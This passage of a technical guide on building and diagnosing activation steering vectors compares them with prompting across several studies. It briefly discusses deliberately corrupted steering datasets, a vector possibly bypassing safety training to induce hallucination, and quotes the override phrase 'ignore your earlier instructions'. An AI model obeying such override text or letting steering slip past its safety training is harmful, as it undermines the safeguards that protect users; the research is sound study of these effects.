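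Even random differences agree somewhat with their average, because each one contributes to it. With n pairs, the agreement expected by chance is about 1/√n, which is 0.2 for 25 pairs and 0.06 for 250. An agreement of 0.2 from 25 pairs is therefore no evidence of a shared direction.

### Do the two classes separate?

The second predictor is how well the vector's direction separates the positive activations from the negative ones. The program projects every activation onto the line through the two class means and computes the discriminability index:

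d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two classes along the line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Suppose the means are at 1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.4, d′ is 5 and the classes hardly overlap. If both are 2, d′ is 1. Assuming normal distributions, a dividing point halfway between the means would then put about 31% of activations on the wrong side.

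Across the 36 datasets, agreement and d′ each had a statistically significant rank correlation with the size of the steering effect and with the share of prompts that moved the wrong way. In the six most steerable datasets, the differences mostly pointed along the vector. In the six least steerable, they were scattered, some at right angles to the vector. The two classes separated completely in easily steered datasets but overlapped in those that were hard to steer.

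These results support using the predictors to choose between candidate datasets, but not to approve a vector without testing it. With 36 datasets, a rank correlation of only about 0.33 is significant, so a significant predictor can still be wrong about a particular behaviour. The two predictors also correlate with each other, so they are not fully independent evidence. All the results come from one model and multiple-choice questions.

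Neither predictor detects a confound that every pair shares, such as formality, because the confound increases both agreement and separation. Both predictors also look better on the pairs used to make the vector than on new pairs, because the vector partly fits accidental features of the original pairs. It is safer to compute them on held-out pairs.

The model may have a linear direction for the behaviour even if the classes separate poorly along v. The thesis illustrates a case in which the classes overlap along the line between their means, but a linear classifier separates them quite well along a different direction.

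Changing the format of the training prompts seems less useful. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which varied in whether they included an answer, an instruction or five worked examples. All seven gave a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Quite different vectors can therefore work about equally well, so a low cosine similarity with someone else's vector is not a sign of failure.

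### Bad examples in the dataset

Faulty examples can cause the same symptoms as a behaviour with no clear direction. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted CAA datasets on purpose to see how much damage steering could tolerate. They used six behaviours and three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, with 800 pairs for each vector and 200 test questions. They replaced some pairs with random characters, swapped the positive and negative answers in some, or inserted pairs for a different behaviour.

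Steering mostly withstood damage to 10–20% of the pairs. Beyond that, the result depended on the type of damage, and simple averaging explains why. Suppose that 30% of the pairs are bad, v is the clean vector, and w is an equally long vector for the inserted behaviour:

| Damage to 30% of pairs | New average | Push left along v | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.7v | 70% | None |
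| Swapped answers | 0.7v − 0.3v = 0.4v | 40% | None |
| Unrelated behaviour (cosine 0) | 0.7v + 0.3w | 70% | 23° |
| Opposed behaviour (cosine −0.67) | 0.7v + 0.3w | 50% | 24° |

The measured vectors broadly followed this pattern. Random text shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction, and did little harm to steering even at 40%. Swapped answers shortened the vector much more and often weakened steering badly above 20%. Pairs for another behaviour changed both the length and the direction.

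Anderson and colleagues kept the strength that suited the clean vector, so some of the loss came from the vector being too short. Searching for the strength again would recover much of it. In the example with 30% swapped answers, multiplying the strength by 2.5 restores the original push. A higher strength doesn't correct a changed direction, because it also increases the push towards the inserted behaviour.

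Inserted pairs are also hard to notice. The vector may still steer the intended behaviour well while strengthening a second one, although in some cases the two larger models did not show the second behaviour. Scores on a 100-question version of MMLU barely changed, so a general benchmark would not have revealed the damage.

The same arithmetic should apply to mean-centring. If 20% of the texts in a fantasy dataset are ordinary web pages, the vector keeps its direction but loses about a fifth of its length. If that 20% is horror stories instead, the vector turns towards horror.

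### What robust averaging repairs

A robust average gives less weight to examples that lie far from the rest. Anderson and colleagues got the best results from a method by Lee and Valiant. It uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data, gives points outside it less weight the farther away they are, and averages again. They applied it separately to the positive and negative activations, then subtracted one average from the other.

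With random text in up to 30% of the pairs, the robust vector steered as well as one made from the good pairs alone. It also nearly matched the clean vector when answers were swapped, except when 40% were swapped. In that case it mainly restored the vector's length, and the angle stayed about the same as with an ordinary average. On undamaged data, robust averaging made almost no difference.

The method was less reliable when the inserted behaviour resembled the intended one. Steering vectors for seeking wealth and seeking power have a cosine similarity of 0.77. When the researchers inserted power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, the robust vector moved closer to power-seeking than the ordinary average did, apparently because the method treated good examples as outliers.

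Most of the other robust methods tested did no better than an ordinary average, possibly because activations do not have the bell-shaped distribution that these methods assume. Using about 8,000 pairs instead of 800 didn't remove the problem either, since the same share of bad examples pulls the average just as far.

The limit of 10–20% may be too high for other behaviours, because Anderson and colleagues chose six that can be steered well with clean data. When the pairs in a dataset already point in different directions, fewer bad pairs are enough to make their average useless.

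### A diagnostic order

The following order starts with the cheapest check. It assumes that the engineer has already tried several layers and strengths.

1. **Read the vector's top tokens.** List the words that the vector promotes most, as ojorgensen did for the story genres. For an ActAdd row, do this separately for each position. If two unrelated vectors have the same list, the offset is probably still in both. Words from a shared style or topic point to nuisance features that the reference set failed to remove. A meaningless list is inconclusive, especially for an early layer, because the vector may act mainly through the layers that follow.

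2. **Compare halves of the data.** Split the examples at random, make a vector from each half, and compute their cosine. For mean-centring, split by whole texts and use separate halves of the reference set too. Subtract the reference mean first, since two uncentred averages will agree almost perfectly just because they share the offset. A low cosine means that there are too few examples or that they conflict. In the thesis, 100 pairs were enough in most datasets for a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500 pairs, and the more steerable datasets needed fewer. Two separate halves will agree somewhat less, because neither is part of the other. If adding examples doesn't raise the cosine, look at the individual differences and remove or regroup the ones that point away from the average.

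3. **Test a random vector of equal norm.** Add it at the same layer and positions. If it changes the target score as much as the steering vector does, the effect comes from disturbing the model and not from the chosen direction. As the earlier random-vector results showed, a large change in the output proves little by itself.

4. **Inspect the effect on each prompt.** Score every prompt with and without steering, count those that move the wrong way, and look at the largest failures. Then group the prompts by answer letter, length, topic and format to see whether one group accounts for them. For free text, generate several replies per prompt, since two replies can differ by chance even without steering. With 100 prompts, a wrong-way share of 40% is only two standard errors from the 50% expected of a vector that does nothing.

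5. **Try held-out prompts.** Use prompts that played no part in making the vector or choosing its settings, including some with a different system message and some that discourage the behaviour. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that researchers usually test a steering method on datasets made for that method. If the vector works only on prompts like its own examples, add examples from the new setting and make it again.

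Comparing halves, agreement, separation and robust averaging all need many examples, so an engineer cannot use them to check a single ActAdd pair. With one pair, the only difference is also the average, so the agreement is exactly 1 however bad the pair is. Each class has only one activation and no spread, so d′ is undefined.

The other four checks work on a single pair, because they need many test prompts but few training examples. To learn whether the pair's wording is the problem, the engineer can write ten or twenty other pairs for the same property, such as "Adore" and "Despise" in place of "Love" and "Hate", and compare their activation differences at matching positions. This gives only a rough answer. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 randomly chosen pairs varied widely, whereas those from 200 or more had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other.

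## Choosing between a prompt pair, a centred mean and a plain prompt

When a vector keeps failing, a plain instruction may do the same job with less work. It makes sense to try an instruction before building a vector, because it takes a minute to write and needs no access to the model's activations. In models trained to follow instructions, prompting has beaten simple steering vectors in most direct comparisons. The clearest exceptions involve personality traits.

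### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a model must work a concept into its reply to an ordinary instruction. It compares prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering vector in two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, while 0, 2 and 2 give 0.

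The researchers had 144 example texts for each of 500 concepts per layer, and half of the texts contained the concept. Their difference-of-means vector is similar to a mean-centred one, but the reference texts were replies to instructions rather than web pages. They tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five others. For the prompting condition, a language model wrote one instruction per concept.

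| Method | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that adjusts activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | Not tested | 0.68 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector learned by training) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A score of 0.24 is very low. It is about the average you would get if one reply in six scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. The figures average over two layers, and the vector did better at the earlier one, but it still scored only about 0.3 there in each model. Prompting improved a lot in the larger model, while the difference of means did not improve. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect simple vectors to catch up with prompting as models grow.

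The vectors could have been better, though, because the texts with and without the concept also differed in other ways. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and the Gemma models wrote those without it, so each vector also contained the difference between the models' writing. The texts with the concept came from a single genre (prose, code or mathematics), whereas the others came from all three. These differences may explain why Xenos and colleagues got higher scores by subtracting the average over other concepts.

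The choice of concepts probably favours prompting too. Wu and colleagues took them from labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many recurring parts. They acknowledge that these labels often describe single tokens and miss abstract ideas. A specific word or topic is easy to ask for in a prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the test instructions were sampled, not designed to suit particular concepts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that the only side effects AxBench measures are those on instruction following and fluency.

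### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested broader behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each one they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged the opposite or something neutral, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. The difference between the two average activations at layer 15 was the steering vector. The competing prompt was just "You are", a description of the behaviour, and the question. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the replies showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100:

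| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's general disposition but can't supply the facts that a role requires. A vector might make a reply sound like a scientist's without making the model recall what Marie Curie discovered. This is plausible, but they steered at only one layer, and they say that other layers might work better for the behaviours that failed.

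The result for personas is also less certain than the table suggests. The table ranks personas below personality traits, but in describing their search over strengths, Bas and Novak report that personas reached some of the highest scores and that personality traits peaked lower. Only the poor result for public figures is consistent throughout the paper.

Steering had an average coherence of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Its average relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted version of GPT-4. These averages cover "all trials", which may include every strength from 1 to 20, and coherence fell towards zero at the highest strengths. A vector with a coherence of 85 at strengths 1 to 5 and 37 at strengths 6 to 20 would also average 49. The averages are good evidence that steering at a badly chosen strength makes text incoherent,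 but they don't show how coherent the text is at a well-chosen strength. For the same reason, it is unclear how coherent the replies behind the score of 90.8 were.

### Whether newer methods have closed the gap

Xenos and colleagues provide the best evidence that a fixed vector can beat a prompt. Their method, which removes unwanted topics from a centred mean, scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher on AxBench than a standard difference of means. Prompting still did best on AxBench, but the method beat prompting in all three of their models on truthfulness, emotion and the "big five" personality traits. The personality result agrees with Bas and Novak's, and both studies suggest that a vector is worth trying for a general disposition. However, Xenos and colleagues tuned their method, and it also needs labelled examples of other concepts.

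Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer an explanation for why fixed vectors often lose. They ran a model on the same reply with and without a steering instruction in the prompt, and subtracted the activations at each token of the reply:

d_i = h_i with the instruction − h_i without it

The size of d_i varied widely between tokens. An instruction to be sycophantic, for example, changed some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all. Adding a fixed vector would reproduce the instruction's effect on that layer only if d_i were the same at every token.

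Suppose an instruction shifts the activations at 20 tokens of a 100-token reply by 10 units each and leaves the other 80 unchanged. A fixed vector with the same total effect shifts every token by 2 units, which is a fifth of the shift required at the 20 tokens and an unnecessary change at the other 80. Raising the vector's strength to 10 units gives the 20 tokens the full shift but makes the unnecessary change five times larger.

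Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a rule that sets the strength separately for each token. CLAS does much the same, but their rule learns to imitate prompted replies. It compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personas. However, the training data comes from prompts that already work, so the method doesn't help an engineer who can't find such a prompt.

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained small additions to the attention weights. On AxBench, these scored 1.51 to 1.62 across six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, compared with 0.97 to 1.53 for prompting. The gap was largest for Llama-3.2-3B and close to zero for Qwen3-4B. Scores from different papers aren't comparable, since prompting the smaller Gemma model scored 1.05 in this paper and about 0.71 in the original AxBench study.

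These results show that changing a model's internals can match or beat a prompt on AxBench, but the methods that did so required training. Nothing published in 2026 suggests that ActAdd or mean-centring, which need no training, would beat a good prompt on that benchmark.

### What a vector offers that a prompt doesn't

Turner and colleagues give three reasons to prefer steering to prompting. The first is that steering strength can vary continuously, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not. Good evidence supports this, including the study with human raters, in which fear and disgust increased steadily with strength. But Bas and Novak found that most behaviours became weaker again at high strengths, which limits the useful range. An engineer can also vary the strength of a prompt somewhat by asking for "slightly" or "extremely" cheerful text.

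The second reason is that a vector takes up no space in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Turner and colleagues call this a small benefit, since some context windows now hold millions of tokens.

The third reason, that a vector may produce effects no prompt can, is mostly speculation. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model might never write eloquent mathematics in response to a prompt, because it has learned that eloquence and mathematics don't occur together, but a vector might activate both abilities at once. They didn't test this. They cite ActAdd's better results than prompting on toxicity and sentiment as support, but the sampling settings in that comparison didn't match, and it used OPT, which wasn't trained to follow instructions.

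Bas and Novak have a more suggestive result. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination (inventing facts). Safety training may make a chat model less likely to follow a request to invent facts, and a vector might bypass that effect. But they tried only one form of prompt, and the judge may have counted some incoherent replies as hallucinations. To show that no prompt has the same effect, researchers would have to search thoroughly for one and not find it.

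A vector may also be harder for a user to override than a prompt, because it isn't an instruction in the text. Heyman and Vandeputte mention attacks such as "ignore your earlier instructions" as a weakness of prompting. However, Tan and colleagues found that steering often had less effect when the prompt discouraged the behaviour, so a vector isn't immune to the user's text.

### Access, data and speed

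Steering requires a model whose activations the engineer can record and change. Turner and colleagues note that commercial APIs generally don't allow this, so in practice the engineer needs an open model or their own.

| Approach | Examples needed | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None, or a few in the prompt | Trying different wordings |
| ActAdd | Two short prompts | Searching for a layer and strength |
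| CAA | Hundreds of paired answers | Writing balanced pairs, then the same search |
| Mean-centring | About 200 target texts and 200 ordinary ones | Collecting varied texts, then the same search |
| Fine-tuning | 72 texts per concept in AxBench | Training, which needs more memory |

Some vectors need less data than this. In Bas and Novak's test with a vegan persona, about ten examples were enough to find a direction. With 100 or more, they could steer more strongly before the text became incoherent.

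Searching for a good strength and layer often takes more compute than making the vector. AxBench tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, which took 140 replies per concept at a single layer, and trying three layers would take 420. An engineer also has to repeat at least part of the search for each new model.

Steering slows text generation only slightly. ActAdd's developers timed it in models of different sizes and found that the relative slowdown shrinks as the model grows. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured the speed of EasySteer, their software for steering within vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and added a vector of zeros to every token at one layer, so that the text stayed the same:

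| Task | Tokens per second, unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, up to 128 tokens | 67.8 | 60.6 | −11% |
| One reply, up to 2,048 tokens | 67.8 | 58.6 | −14% |
| Many replies, up to 128 tokens | 10,248 | 9,194 | −10% |
| Many replies, up to 2,048 tokens | 7,563 | 7,244 | −4% |

Steering at all 28 layers instead of one was barely slower, at 8,991 tokens per second for many short replies, so most of the slowdown from steering seems to come from interrupting the model's normal code rather than from the addition. The choice of software affects speed far more. With many long replies and steering at every layer, EasySteer was 11 times as fast as one older tool and 22 times as fast as another.

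### A procedure for choosing

1. Check whether the activations are accessible. If they aren't, use a prompt.
2. Write the best prompt you can. For a model without instruction tuning, use worked examples instead of an instruction. Score at least 100 replies for the target, readability and accuracy, and stop if they are good enough.
3. If the replies fail because the model lacks facts, put the facts in the prompt. A vector is unlikely to supply them.
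4. Otherwise, choose a vector from the table below and search for its settings. Keep it only if it beats the prompt on new requests.

| What you have | Vector to make | What to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| A clear opposite and no data | ActAdd, from one pair | The opposite prompt |
| A clear opposite and many examples | CAA | The opposite answers to the same questions |
| Examples but no opposite | Mean-centring | Ordinary text |
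| Examples and matched texts that lack only the wanted property | Difference of means | The matched texts |

Matched texts are better than ordinary text, and you can often make them by rewriting the examples to remove the wanted property.

It helps to decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the extra work. With 200 replies per method and success rates near 70%, a difference of less than about nine percentage points could easily be due to chance.

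### A kinder tone

Kindness has a clear opposite, so one pair of prompts is enough for a first attempt. "Love" minus "Hate" is a poor choice for customer service because it can produce declarations of love. A better pair would be "I speak kindly to people" and "I speak harshly to people", with the activations for the harsh sentence subtracted from those for the kind one. The engineer should check that both sentences have the same number of tokens.

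In GPT-2-XL, reasonable first settings are layer 6 and strength 5, which worked for "Love" minus "Hate". In another model, a reasonable starting point is a quarter of the way through the layers at a relative norm of 0.25, doubling the norm until the tone changes or the text deteriorates. The vector should go at the start of the user's message, which must be longer than the prompts in the pair.

The test messages should include polite questions, angry complaints and harmful requests. Raters who don't know which method produced each reply can score its kindness. A separate check should confirm that prices, dates and refusals haven't changed.

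If the first prompt pair fails, it's worth trying about ten others. It's reasonable to give up if none of them beats the instruction "Reply kindly", or if the replies become kinder only when they also lose facts or comply with harmful requests. An engineer with hundreds of questions, each with a kind and a harsh answer, could try contrastive activation addition (CAA) before giving up.

### Shakespearean style

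Shakespearean style has no obvious opposite, but plenty of examples are available. The simplest vector is the average activation over 200 varied passages of Shakespeare minus the average over 200 passages of ordinary text. However, this vector would also reflect kings, daggers, line breaks and speakers' names. Modern English versions of the same passages, with the same layout, are a better reference. If a language model writes the modern versions, its own style becomes part of the difference. Having the same model write both versions avoids that, but the vector then represents the model's imitation of Shakespeare.

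A fixed vector may suit changes that affect the whole text, such as its language or format. Jafari and colleagues compared the changes their method made with CAA vectors for 150 concepts. The two agreed most for these whole-text changes and less for ones such as how to frame an argument. But agreement between two methods doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Bas and Novak found that steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than the baseline at writing in capital letters.

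The settings Jorgensen and colleagues used for story genres are a sensible start: layer 3 and strength 60 in GPT-2 Small, or layer 25 and strength 3 in Llama-2 7B, at the final token. The test prompts should be about modern subjects, such as a delayed train. Raters can then judge separately whether the reply sounds Shakespearean and whether it still discusses the train. Counting words such as "thou" is a useful extra check, provided the word list comes from passages that were not used to make the vector.

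The steering vector isn't worth using if the model starts writing about castles in modern English, since the vector has then captured the subject but missed the style. For a chat model, it also isn't worth using if the prompt "Answer in the style of Shakespeare" works just as well, which is quite likely.

### A country's capital

Here the examples are short lists, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", which the model has to continue with the next capital. The vector is the activation at the last token, averaged over many such lists. Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the average activation for ordinary text from this vector, which raised accuracy in GPT-J. A more closely matched baseline uses only the final country and colon, such as "Peru:", and averages the last-token activation over the same final countries. Subtracting this baseline removes the contribution of the country and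 the colon, and leaves what the worked examples add.

Lists with the capitals in the wrong order still lead the model to predict some capital city, so subtracting their activations would remove part of the wanted effect, even though these lists might look like an even better match.

In GPT-J, a reasonable starting point is layer 15 of 28, which worked for Jorgensen and colleagues, with the vector added at the final token. With the matched reference, strength 1 is the natural first choice because it reproduces the average shift that the worked examples cause. Success is measured by the share of correct capitals for countries that appeared in none of the lists. The results can be compared with runs on the same countries with no vector, with a random vector of the same length, and with the worked examples left in the prompt.

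A plain prompt shows whether steering is worth trying. If the model can't name a country's capital after five worked examples, a vector made from those examples is very unlikely to help. If it can, the prompt is enough, and a vector is useful only to save context space or to study how the model recalls capitals. Even for those purposes, the vector isn't worth using if it does no better than a random vector or makes the model answer "Paris" for every country.
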